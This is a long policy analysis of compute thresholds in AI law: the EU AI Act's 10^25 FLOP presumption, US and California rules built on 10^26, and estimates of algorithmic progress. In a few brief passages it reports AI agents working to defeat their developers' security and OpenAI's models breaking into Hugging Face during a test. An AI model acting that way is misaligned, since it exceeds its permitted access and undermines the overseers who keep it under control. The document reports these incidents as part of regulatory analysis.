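If legislators had decided that a general model has no high-risk purpose, OpenAI would have had no duties beyond disclosure, and an employer who used ChatGPT to choose between applicants would have been responsible for a model whose design and training data it couldn't see. Deciding that a general model has every high-risk purpose would have put the heaviest duties on a chatbot used mostly for help with writing emails, and Sweden's permit system had the same problem with Palme's bulletin board.

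The member states' governments, which negotiate through the Council of the EU, agreed their position a week after ChatGPT came out. They favoured applying some of the high-risk duties to general-purpose systems but left the details for later. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted instead for a separate set of duties for developers of "foundation models", the large models on which other companies build their products.

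### The dispute of November 2023

By the autumn, negotiators were discussing light duties for all such models and heavier ones for the most powerful. France, Germany and Italy objected, and a meeting on 10 November broke down. In a joint paper later that month, the three governments argued that the law should regulate applications because the risks lay there. They proposed that developers follow codes of conduct and publish a description of each model, with no penalties at first.

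Governments that could have blocked the law made the same argument as Chollet in the same month. France and Germany also had young companies to protect, Mistral and Aleph Alpha, which they hoped would compete with the American laboratories. Both companies had lobbied against binding rules on models. Supporters of such rules replied that exempting the developers would push the whole burden onto smaller European companies that built products on American models.

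The negotiators reached a compromise on 8 December, after three days of talks. Every provider of a general-purpose model would have to document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content. Only providers of models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of harm on a very large scale, would have further duties, such as testing for dangerous abilities and protecting the model from theft. Developers of open-source models would be exempt from some of the documentation unless their models posed systemic risk. The compromise kept the three governments' codes of conduct in the form of a code of practice. Signing it is voluntary, but companies have to meet the duties it covers either way.

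The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that the Act "initially" sets the threshold at 10^25 FLOP to capture the most advanced models, which a handful of companies were then developing. That description was accurate in December 2023. According to estimates in Epoch AI's *Models over 1e25 FLOP*, hardly any models had reached the threshold by then besides GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, Inflection-2 and Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra.

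It didn't stay accurate for long. Three months later Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, predicted in *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* (2024) that the EU would have to regulate far more companies than it expected. He reasoned that many companies had already spent more than $10 million on a training run, and guessed that the new Mistral Large was above the threshold. Epoch AI later estimated the model's training compute at 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. The estimate is rough because it is based on the reported cost of training, but it suggests that Mistral, France's leading AI company, had trained a model above the threshold within three months of the compromise.

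### How a model comes under the extra duties

Compute alone doesn't decide whether a model has systemic risk. The legal test is whether it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. As the European Commission's *Article 51* shows, the law presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The procedure, which the European Commission's *Article 52* sets out, then works as follows:

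1. The provider notifies the Commission within two weeks of meeting the test, or of learning that a model will meet it. A company that plans a training run of 5 × 10^25 FLOP therefore can't wait until the run is over.
2. With the notification, the provider may argue that its model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk. It has to prove this from what the model can do, and if the Commission isn't convinced, the model stays in the group.
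3. The Commission can also designate a model that is below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of independent scientists. It considers the number of parameters, the training data, the compute, how many people and businesses use the model, and how far the model can act by itself or use other software.
4. A provider whose model the Commission has designated can ask for a reassessment after six months, if it has new reasons.
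5. The Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk and keep it up to date, though it may protect trade secrets.

The Act therefore combines a capability threshold that rises every few months, as the most advanced models improve, with a compute threshold that stays the same until someone changes it. A model trained with 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP was among the best in the world in early 2024. A similar model released today would be far behind the leading models, but the law would still presume that it matched them unless its provider proved otherwise.

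Article 51 requires the Commission to change the threshold when necessary to "reflect the state of the art". The Commission does this through a delegated act, which takes effect unless Parliament or the Council objects within a few months. The article lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as possible reasons for a change. Its wording suggests the threshold should keep up with the leading models, which would mean raising it, as American officials did with the export limits on computers.

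### The guidelines of 2025

The duties on models began to apply on 2 August 2025. Two weeks earlier, the Commission had published guidelines that aren't binding but show how the Commission will enforce the law. Besides the rules on counting compute, they include a rough test, under which a model is general-purpose if training it took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. This gives the EU a second, much lower compute threshold, which GPT-3 would have passed in 2020. A smaller variant of a large model counts as general-purpose if the large one does, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025).

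The guidelines also had to say what happens when one company modifies another's model. A company takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. For the largest Llama 3 model, that is

3.8 × 10^25 ÷ 3 ≈ 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP

which is itself above the systemic-risk threshold. If the company can't find out the original figure, it uses a third of 10^25 instead. Hardly any fine-tuning comes close to either amount, so the rule spares thousands of small firms. But it also says little about danger, because removing a model's safeguards by fine-tuning takes very little compute.

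### How many models, and whose

As of mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models from 12 developers at or above 10^25 FLOP, including models from the Saudi oil company Aramco and the chipmaker Nvidia. It thought another 22 were probably below the threshold but couldn't be sure. The number above it must be considerably higher now. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported for the regulatory news service MLex that tens more would pass the threshold within months. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts a total of 103 to 306 by the end of 2028.

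These counts depend on a lot of guesswork. Where a developer published too little, Epoch AI estimated compute from test scores. When it tried this method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. It estimated 2.0 × 10^25 FLOP for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, which is above the threshold, but the true figure was 6.3 × 10^24, which is below it. The Commission can demand better figures from the companies, but it mostly has to believe them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) points out that no government has an independent technical way to check how much compute a developer used.

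The count also differs from the caseload of the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises models. Some of the Chinese models on Epoch AI's list may never have been on the European market. Providers of models released before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to Sorbonne University's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. This later deadline applies to nearly the whole list, and companies will have retired many of these models by then.

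Providers don't have to announce that they have notified the Commission, so outsiders depend on the official list to know who has, though the first enforcement measures give some indication. The Commission gained the power to enforce the duties on 2 August 2026, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026). Three weeks later the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Borak (2026) reports that they went to more than 30 companies in America, Europe and Asia. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions, so the Office must have a working idea of who they are.

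Compliance with the simpler duties is patchy. In August 2026, the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin assessed 39 summaries of training content and found 20 still missing. The lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* also criticises Google for covering whole families of quite different models in a single document. The AI Office has more than 140 staff, with over 40 in its safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. That is probably enough staff for a dozen developers, but they would struggle if a hundred or more models each needed a proper review.

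Another difficulty is models that a company uses only in-house. After OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test in July 2026, Brando Benifei, who had led Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post. Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the Act may cover models that a company never releases.

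### Proposals to change the number

Bertuzzi reports that by April 2026, experts and several EU governments had urged the Commission to update the threshold, but the Commission hadn't committed to doing so. Ansari cites a proposal to raise the threshold to 10^26 FLOP and add regular reviews. Epoch AI gives compute figures for 25 of the models on its list, and only two of those, Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4, are above 10^26 FLOP.

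Van der Geest would compare each new model with the best models at the time instead of using a fixed threshold. Since the Act already defines high-impact capabilities that way, this would in effect drop the presumption and rely on the test behind it. The Commission would then have to test many more models, and a provider couldn't know in advance how its own model would rank.

Others accept the threshold but want it supplemented. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, notes that it ignores inference compute and concludes that it is useful for a first selection but insufficient by itself. The Act addresses this by allowing the Commission to designate models below the threshold. However, the Commission gave low priority to the criteria for doing so in its plans for 2026, according to an internal document described in Bertuzzi (2026), *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation*.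 Without usable criteria, the Act relies more on the threshold than its drafters intended.

### The use rules needed repair too

The high-risk duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026, or a year later for AI built into products such as medical devices. They depended on technical standards that would define, for example, adequate human oversight of hiring software, but the standards were late. In November 2025 the Commission proposed amendments called the Digital Omnibus, which became law in July 2026, days before the original deadline. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the amendments moved the duties to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products.

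The Omnibus also filled a gap in the list of banned practices, which did not cover "nudification" apps. These apps turn an ordinary photograph of someone into a fake nude. The Commission wrote the list in 2021, before good image generators were widely available, and the Act's main response to deepfakes was to require a label, which does not help the person in the picture. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned AI systems that generate sexually explicit images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material.

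The ban is the kind of regulation Chollet wanted. A compute threshold would have been useless, since Epoch AI found no image generator above 10^25 FLOP. But the ban shows that a list of harmful uses becomes outdated when people invent new ones.

| Part of the Act | Original start | Start after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Eight banned practices | February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties on general-purpose models | August 2025, enforced from August 2026 | Unchanged |
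| Disclosure for chatbots and deepfakes | August 2026 | Unchanged, but older systems had until December 2026 to add machine-readable marks |
| High-risk uses | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products | August 2027 | August 2028 |
| Ban on nudification apps and child abuse material | None | December 2026 |

The bans on certain uses took effect first. The duties on high-risk systems, which include software like the Dutch tax agency's, were the core of the 2021 design. But they will take effect more than two years after the duties on models, which negotiators added at the end.

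The duties on models were easier to start because they apply to a few dozen companies and one central office enforces them, so their earlier start doesn't show that compute thresholds are the better kind of rule. The high-risk duties will apply to employers, banks, schools and hospitals across 27 countries, mostly under national authorities. Countries had until August 2025 to tell the Commission which office would be their contact point, but by March 2026 only eight had done so, according to Yicai.

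The EU has amended the Act's rules on uses but not its compute threshold, although the threshold is much easier to change than the list of banned uses. The Commission can change the threshold of 10^25, or add to the list of high-risk uses, by delegated act. A new ban requires Parliament and the Council to amend the Act itself. They banned nudification apps within eight months of the Commission's proposal for the Omnibus, and the threshold was still 10^25 when the amended Act took effect.

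## The 10^26 line in American law, 2023 to 2026

President Joe Biden introduced the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP, ten times the European figure, in Executive Order 14110 of 30 October 2023. California's legislators copied the number, so it remained in use after the order ended. In December 2026 California legislators proposed lowering it to 10^25, the European threshold, while most proposals in Europe have been to raise that threshold.

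### Executive Order 14110

The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the President demand information from industry. It told the Commerce Department to require reports from any company training, or planning to train, a "dual-use foundation model". The order defined this as a general-purpose model with at least tens of billions of parameters that could seriously endanger security, for example by helping a non-expert make a biological weapon. The company had to describe the training, its safety test results and how it protected the parameters from theft, but it didn't need permission to go ahead.

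Nobody could say exactly which models met that description, so the order set provisional thresholds until the Commerce Department wrote better ones:

- 10^26 operations to train an ordinary model
- 10^23 operations to train a model mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA
- 10^20 operations per second for a cluster of computers in one data centre

At top speed, a cluster of 10^20 FLOP/s would complete 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or about twelve days.

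The order didn't explain these numbers. Epoch AI puts GPT-4's training compute at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so 10^26 was roughly five times what the best-known model of the day had used. No known model had reached that threshold, which was meant for the next generation. The biological threshold was a thousand times lower, which implies that the same amount of compute can mean very different things in different fields. GPT-3 used about three times the compute of the biological threshold, so it would have exceeded that threshold if OpenAI had trained it on gene sequences. In June 2024 the start-up EvolutionaryScale announced ESM3, a protein model that took about 10^24 FLOP, ten times the biological threshold.

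In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly, and expected the rule to affect no more than 15 companies. President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the rule was final. Four weeks later Elon Musk's company xAI released Grok-3, one of the two models that Epoch AI lists above 10^26. Because the order covered training in progress, xAI probably should have reported the model before Trump revoked the order.

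The order therefore says very little about whether thresholds age badly. It lasted less than 15 months and ended because the presidency changed hands.

### SB 1047 and the veto

In February 2024, California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, the bill that Ng attacked with his comparison to electric motors. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have needed a written safety plan, a yearly outside audit and a way to shut the model down completely. They could still have released a model unless it posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass deaths or $500 million of damage.

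The cost threshold was at first the higher of the two. At the rental price Heim and Koessler used, 10^26 FLOP cost about $70 million, so a developer could have used about 1.4 × 10^26 before spending $100 million. The gap would then have widened, because $100 million buys more compute every year as chips improve. Under the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, the dollar figure would also have risen with inflation. This would have helped small developers, but it is an odd way to keep dangerous abilities covered, since the compute needed for a given ability falls over time.

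Under the bill, the state's Government Operations Agency could set a new compute figure by regulation from 2027. The figure would remain 10^26 until the agency did so.

The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he argued that smaller, specialised models might prove "equally or even more dangerous" than the ones the bill covered, and that singling out the largest could give the public a "false sense of security". The Livermore laboratory had used the same phrase about export limits that ignored clusters. Newsom also objected that the bill would have applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model, without considering whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data.

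The objection about context, which Chollet and Ng make, favours use rules, but the objection about small models doesn't. If a small model can be as dangerous as a large one, a legislature might reasonably cover both, which would mean more regulation of development. Newsom named no small model that was as dangerous, and a rule that misses some dangerous models can still be useful for the ones it covers. His stronger complaint was that the duties were too heavy. *California Takes Another Crack at Regulating AI* reports that he called the bill too stringent and restrictive.

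### Compute as a first screen

Newsom then asked a group of researchers for advice. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), came out in June and includes a chapter on how a law should decide whom it covers. A legislature can use traits of the developer (such as its number of employees), the cost of training, the model's performance in tests, or the model's effects once people are using it. The report assesses each measure by how early a developer can know the result, how hard it is to work out, and whether an outsider can check it.

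Compute is known earlier than test results, which also depend on who runs the tests, and earlier than the number of users, which is unknown until after release. But it is the least informative about harm. The report concludes that compute is the most attractive of the cost measures for now, and that a law should use it as a first screen alongside other information. It also concludes that general measures of a company's size are less suitable, since a small firm can build a very capable model.

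This is close to what Heim and Koessler recommended a year earlier. The report also says that legislators need a way to update a threshold and should be ready to replace compute as the measure if it stops being useful. A law that allows changes only to the number doesn't provide for replacing the measure.

### SB 53 and its sister laws

Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, exactly a year after his veto. It took effect in January 2026 and kept the figure of 10^26, which now included the compute for fine-tuning and other later changes to a model. It works in two steps:

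1. A company becomes a "frontier developer" when it trains, or starts to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. It must publish a basic report with each new model of that size and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or tell the authorities within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. It also may not punish employees who report serious risks.
2. If the company and its affiliates had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year, it is a "large frontier developer". It must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it, and send the state summaries of the risks from models it uses internally. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage in a single incident.

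Meta's revenue is far above $500 million, but its largest Llama 3 model took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train, so that model alone would not bring Meta under the law. A start-up with $50 million in revenue and a model that took 2 × 10^26 FLOP to train would have only the lighter duties.

Newsom's two objections to SB 1047 apply equally to SB 53, the law he signed, which leaves out small models and covers large ones regardless of where they are used. But SB 53 places a lighter burden on companies. It mostly requires them to disclose what they are doing, and it doesn't let the state block a release. This fits Heim and Koessler's principle that a crude measure should carry light duties. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes the law as a response to a dilemma, since acting early may entrench bad policy but waiting may leave people exposed. SB 53 lets companies design their own precautions, requires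 them to disclose the evidence, and gives officials some power to check it.

The law is less adaptable than SB 1047 would have been. An earlier version of its bill let the state's attorney general update the definition of a large developer by regulation, according to a July 2025 analysis for the California Assembly. By September legislators had removed this power to meet opponents' concerns, a later Assembly analysis shows. They also dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million.

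The law kept a yearly review of its definitions. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must consider whether they still fit the technology and recommend changes, which only the legislature can make. The department must weigh much the same factors as those in the experts' report, including how early a developer can tell that the law applies and whether outsiders can verify that it does.

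| Measure | Training threshold | Other test | Who could change the compute figure | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | 10^26, or 10^23 for biological models | None | Commerce Department | Revoked January 2025 |
| SB 1047 | 10^26 | $100 million training cost | Government Operations Agency | Vetoed September 2024 |
| SB 53 | 10^26 | $500 million revenue, for the heavier duties | Legislature | In force since January 2026 |

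New York followed in December 2025, when Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act. She and the legislature agreed on amendments that brought it close to SB 53, with the same compute and revenue thresholds, though New York allows only 72 hours to report a safety incident. Illinois has since passed SB 315. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups the three as laws on transparency, safety plans and incident reporting.

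### McCandlish's disclosure

On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that outsiders had generally overestimated how much compute the company used. Most of the Claude models it released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, some considerably less. 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that these included models that advanced the frontier of AI capabilities.

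Under SB 53, a model trained with less than 10^26 operations isn't a frontier model, however capable it is. The law still applies to Anthropic if the company has trained a model above that threshold, but it requires no report on the release of models below it. McCandlish added that relying on 10^26 alone had left the break-in at Hugging Face outside regulation.

He gave no figures for individual models and did not explain how Anthropic counts compute. "Most" allows exceptions, and those may be the models that matter most. In *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), the commenter Vladimir Nesov points out that the largest models, Claude Mythos and Claude Fable, could well be above 10^26. According to backslashN, McCandlish clarified that the figure includes training done after the first large run.

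Methods of counting training compute differ in how they treat synthetic training text and distillation. Anthropic could be below 10^26 operations by its own count and above it by another, and outsiders can't tell without knowing which method the company used.

Still, the disclosure is strong evidence that the threshold misses some of the models it was meant to catch. McCandlish had no obvious reason to understate the company's compute, since he was arguing for a rule that would cover more of its models. The disclosure also suggests that outsiders' estimates deserve less trust. Nesov had guessed that the Claude Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10^26 FLOP, but lowered his guess after reading the statement. Epoch AI's estimate that Claude Opus 4 exceeded 10^26 may also be too high, although that model dates from 2025 and McCandlish was talking about 2026.

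### California's second look

California had already begun to reconsider its law. In September 2026 Newsom signed the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) on AI safety, which cites apparent attempts to make biological weapons with AI products, and AI agents that had worked to defeat their developers' security. According to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026), the order revived parts of the bill he had vetoed two years earlier.

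The order led to a report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, which the Government Operations Agency published on 18 November after consulting four outside experts. Johnson (2026), in *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, calls its recommendations sweeping. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) lists the main ones:

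- The state would set baseline safety standards for all AI companies, in place of the plans they now write for themselves.
- Independent testers would check models during training, development and use.
- In an emergency, the state could order a company to shut a model down.
- The state could also cap "recursive self-improvement", in which an AI model designs its own successor without human help.

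None of these depends on a particular number of FLOP. If "all AI companies" is meant literally, the baseline standards would not need a compute threshold. The recommendations also bring back several things that SB 53 had left out, notably outside checks and a shutdown power. Who is covered therefore matters much more, because a slightly wrong threshold would affect whose model the state can shut down, not just who has to publish a report.

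The bill that followed, AB 1, does have a compute threshold. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced it in the State Assembly on 7 December, and it would rewrite SB 53, place independent evaluators inside the companies and lower the threshold to 10^25. Mowshowitz reads AB 1 as carrying out the November report's recommendations and in places going further, and he strongly endorses it, subject to some technical repairs. SB 27, a bill on pacing AI research introduced the same day, also uses 10^25. There is a fair chance that the next governor will be sympathetic to the bills, because Xavier Becerra, who was elected to succeed Newsom, has promised to work with the legislature on the November report's recommendations from January (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *Policy can still work on short timelines*).

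A threshold of 10^25 in California would match the EU's. The larger Llama 3 model from 2024 would exceed it, and Kimi K3 probably would too.

### The dispute over 10^25

Anthropic supported SB 53 and described its threshold of 10^26 operations as a starting point. Since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 for models from large developers. McCandlish thinks the lower threshold may affect Anthropic more than most competitors, because he believes Anthropic trains its models more efficiently and so has more of them between 10^25 and 10^26. He can't be sure, since competitors keep their numbers secret.

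Public argument over the proposal began in October, when Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. David Sacks, who had advised the Trump administration on AI, responded the next day. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes his prediction that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". He thought some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to true frontier companies.

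Sacks returned to the subject on 30 November, saying that leading models take about 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the proposed threshold (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*, 2026). Developers of much weaker models would therefore have to follow rules written for the strongest. Rich companies could afford to comply more easily than small ones, and so might gain a competitive advantage.

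Four days later, McCandlish's disclosure weakened the argument that frontier models were far above the proposed line. If some of the models that advanced the frontier took less than 10^26 operations to train, they were less than ten times above it. Sacks could still be right about the very largest models, which may be near 10^27, but a threshold also has to cover capable models that took little compute.

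His argument about start-ups is stronger, especially in the long run. A well-funded start-up can already afford a training run of that size, and the price will fall. A fixed threshold of 10^25 with no other condition would eventually cover many ordinary companies, just as the 1996 limits on computer exports came to cover desktops.

A second condition, such as SB 53's revenue test or SB 27's spending test, would remove most of this problem. A start-up could then train a model of 5 × 10^25 FLOP and avoid the heavier duties. The choice between 10^25 and 10^26 would matter mostly for large companies, which can afford the paperwork. But either test would also exempt a small company with an unusually dangerous model from those duties, which is why the experts of 2025 were wary of relying on a developer's size.

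The main bill in Congress also bases its rules on the developer. Representatives Jay Obernolte, Scott Franklin and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026, after a draft in June. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), its duties vary with the size of a frontier developer and include risk plans, independent audits and incident reports. Franklin said the bill was aimed at only a handful of companies. The bill's approach is similar to the one Ball and Ramakrishnan proposed.

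A proposed ballot measure in California, the *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, would use an even wider range of criteria to decide which companies it covers. These include a market value above $10 billion, more than 500 employees working on AI, and training with more than 10^26 operations, a figure that a new commission could adjust. A separate requirement concerns what the company's systems can do. A company would find it hard to avoid all of these criteria by training one model slightly more efficiently, but it would also need a lot of legal advice to find out whether the law applied.

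Safety advocates disliked Anthropic's draft mainly for reasons other than its compute figure. Under the draft, the Commerce Department would need a federal court's approval to block a model. It would have to show a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of over $1 billion in damage, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, objects that the draft neither sets standards for the private evaluators who would examine the models nor lets the Commerce Department write any. With its low threshold, the draft would cover more models than SB 53, but it could give the government little power over them.

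Anthropic's draft and the July version of the FRONTIER Act would both override the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois. Anthropic has promised to reword its provision. In November Trahan published a new version of the act that would set a federal minimum, leaving states more room for laws like AB 1.

A disagreement about Chollet's broader claim underlies the argument over numbers. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that a model's usefulness for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on the safeguards its developers build and how they test them. If he is right, some regulation has to apply to developers, whatever the threshold. Sacks accepts this for true frontier companies, so he and Amodei mostly disagree about where the frontier is.

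### A bad number, a bad proxy or a slow review

The simplest reading of McCandlish's disclosure is that 10^26 was too high. The executive order set that threshold in 2023 for models that didn't yet exist, and developers then learned to get much more from each operation. A threshold of 10^25 would cover many of the models that 10^26 misses.

This repair has a limited life. If methods improve between threefold and sixtyfold a year, the range that Barnett cites, a tenfold cut in the threshold makes up for

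log 10 ÷ log 3 ≈ 2.1 years

of progress at the slowest rate, and for about seven months at the fastest. The legislature would then have to cut it again, and each cut would bring in more small developers unless the law had a second condition. If the rate is anywhere near the top of that range, the fault lies with the proxy and no fixed number will last.

McCandlish seems to think both are partly to blame. He proposes a lower number but says that rules should also consider what a model can do and how much AI is speeding up research. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, his colleague Kaplan (2026) discusses another measure, a model's error in predicting text after the first stage of training. OpenAI's chief scientist had suggested that companies use it to set voluntary limits on their own progress. Unlike a count of operations, this measure accounts for better methods,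 but it leaves out everything a model learns in the later stages.

SB 53 could also cover Anthropic's smaller models by keeping 10^26 as the test of who is a frontier developer and applying its duties to all of that developer's most capable models. This would miss a company efficient enough to build a leading model without ever training above 10^26, but no such company is known.

The review clause can hardly be said to have worked. The Department of Technology's first recommendations were not due until January 2027, and the pressure to change the law came from the break-in, Newsom's order and a company's voluntary statement. The comparison with Europe also weakens the case for flexible procedures. The European Commission can change its figure without new legislation but has not done so since 2023. California's legislators kept that power for themselves, and they had a bill to change their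 figure before the law was a year old.

The review also lacks information. SB 53 doesn't require a company to tell the state how much compute it used for a model below the threshold, and developers keep these figures secret from competitors. McCandlish said that publishing even a rough figure would do Anthropic some harm. The Department therefore has no reliable way to tell whether highly capable models are appearing below 10^26, which is the main thing it needs to know to decide whether the threshold is too high. A short confidential report on every large training run, starting well below the level at which the other duties begin, would fix this with fairly little effort.

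## Whether training compute still identifies the most capable models

A compute threshold can become outdated in two ways. As chips get cheaper and budgets grow, ordinary models cross a threshold that only the leading developers could once reach. Developers also learn to get more capability from the same amount of compute, so a model as dangerous as the ones legislators had in mind can stay below the threshold. Raising the threshold eases the first problem but makes the second worse.

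Suppose a legislature adopts a threshold of 10^25 FLOP, the largest training runs grow fourfold a year, and the compute needed for a given ability halves every eight months. After two years, the legislature would have to raise the threshold sixteenfold, to 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP, to keep covering only the largest runs, but cut it to an eighth, or 1.25 × 10^24 FLOP, to keep covering the same abilities. These two thresholds differ by a factor of 128. American officials who raised the speed limits on exported computers mostly had to keep up with faster machines, but for AI the fall in the compute needed for a given ability matters too.

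### How many models will pass a fixed threshold

In April 2025 about 30 public models had taken more than 10^25 FLOP to train, and 2 had taken more than 10^26. Kumar and Manning forecast that by the end of 2028 there would be about 165 above the lower figure and 81 above the higher one. Their range for the higher figure runs from 45 to 148. They reached these numbers in three steps:

1. They projected the total compute that the world will spend on AI, which grows about 4.1-fold a year in their median case.
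2. They assumed that 40% of it would go to training models for release in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in the two years after that. The rest goes to experiments and to running finished models.
3. They divided the training share among runs of different sizes, following the pattern of 2017 to 2023. In those years, runs ten times larger took roughly ten times as much compute in total.

The third step implies that about as many models use between 10% and 100% of the largest run's training compute as use between 1% and 10%. As the largest runs grow, more of these tenfold bands lie above a fixed threshold, so each year adds more models above the threshold than the year before.

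A threshold can instead move with the largest training run. Kumar and Manning expect that a law covering every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest run to date would apply to 14 to 16 new models a year, with little change through 2028. If that run had used 5 × 10^26 FLOP, for example, the law would cover models above 5 × 10^25 FLOP.

Setting the threshold at a tenth of the largest training run would keep a regulator's workload steady. But a model that needed safety tests last year could have an equally capable successor that needs none this year, because another developer has trained a bigger model. A single run of 10^28 FLOP would exempt every model trained with less than 10^27 FLOP. The regulator would also have to know the size of the largest run, which its developer probably keeps secret.

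The forecast for 10^26 now looks a little high. It depends on the share of compute that developers put into training the models they release, which can change. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that GPT-5, OpenAI's main release of 2025, took less training compute than GPT-4.5 from earlier that year, because OpenAI focused on further training a smaller model. McCandlish disclosed that most of Anthropic's 2026 models also stayed below 10^26. The count for 10^25, however, may be too low, because Kumar and Manning used a database of notable models that leaves out many obscure ones.

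### How researchers measure algorithmic progress

Researchers usually measure improvements in training methods by the compute they save. If a new method lets a developer use 10^24 FLOP to reach performance that used to take 3 × 10^24, the efficiency gain is threefold. They usually call such gains "algorithmic progress", including those that come from better training data.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* describes two ways to estimate how much less compute a given ability requires each year. The first is to choose a test score, find the models that reached it with the least compute at different dates, and fit a line through them. There are often only a handful of such models, so the line can give ridiculous results, such as a 30,000-fold improvement in a year. The second is to fit a statistical model of compute, date and ability to many AI models at once. This uses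 more data but needs more assumptions. One such study assumed that all laboratories have equally good methods at any given time, which is plainly false. Parker Whitfill argued that progress might be as much as nine times slower than the study estimated.

Both approaches need each model's training compute, which companies often don't publish. They also need a test that stays informative for years, but most tests become too easy well before that.

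The best-known estimate comes from a 2024 paper by Ho and colleagues, who studied models from 2012 to 2023. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes it as a halving of the compute needed for a given performance about every eight months. President Biden's order set its threshold of 10^26 in October 2023. Over the following three years, or 36 months, that rate gives

36 ÷ 8 = 4.5 halvings

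10^26 ÷ 2^4.5 ≈ 4.4 × 10^24 FLOP

By October 2026, a developer could match a model trained with 10^26 operations and the methods of 2023 while using less than half the EU's compute threshold, and less compute than Meta used for its 70-billion-parameter Llama 3. The compute needed would have fallen below 10^25 operations in about January 2026. California's proposal to lower its threshold to 10^25 would therefore already be late, if the aim is to cover the abilities that 10^26 operations would have produced when the order came out. The comparison is partly hypothetical, because nobody had trained a model that large with the methods of 2023.

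### Why the estimates differ so much

Several later estimates are much higher. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from MIRI, the institute behind the draft treaty on superintelligence, finds that the compute needed to reach a given capability fell 16- to 60-fold a year among models from 2023 to 2025. Epoch AI's best guess is tenfold, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold, though the researcher who made the estimate says the best guess might change from day to day.

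Patel and Han's experiment in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (2026) is at the other end. They trained small models on different combinations of public model-building recipes and public text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025, then compared the models' scores on ten fairly easy tests. Better data had made training 12 times more efficient, and better model designs had made it 3.7 times more efficient. The two gains were mostly independent, so they multiply to about 44-fold over six years, or 1.9-fold a year.

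| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly fall in compute needed | Compute that would match 10^26 FLOP after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Small models, 2019–2025 | about 1.9-fold | 1.5 × 10^25 |
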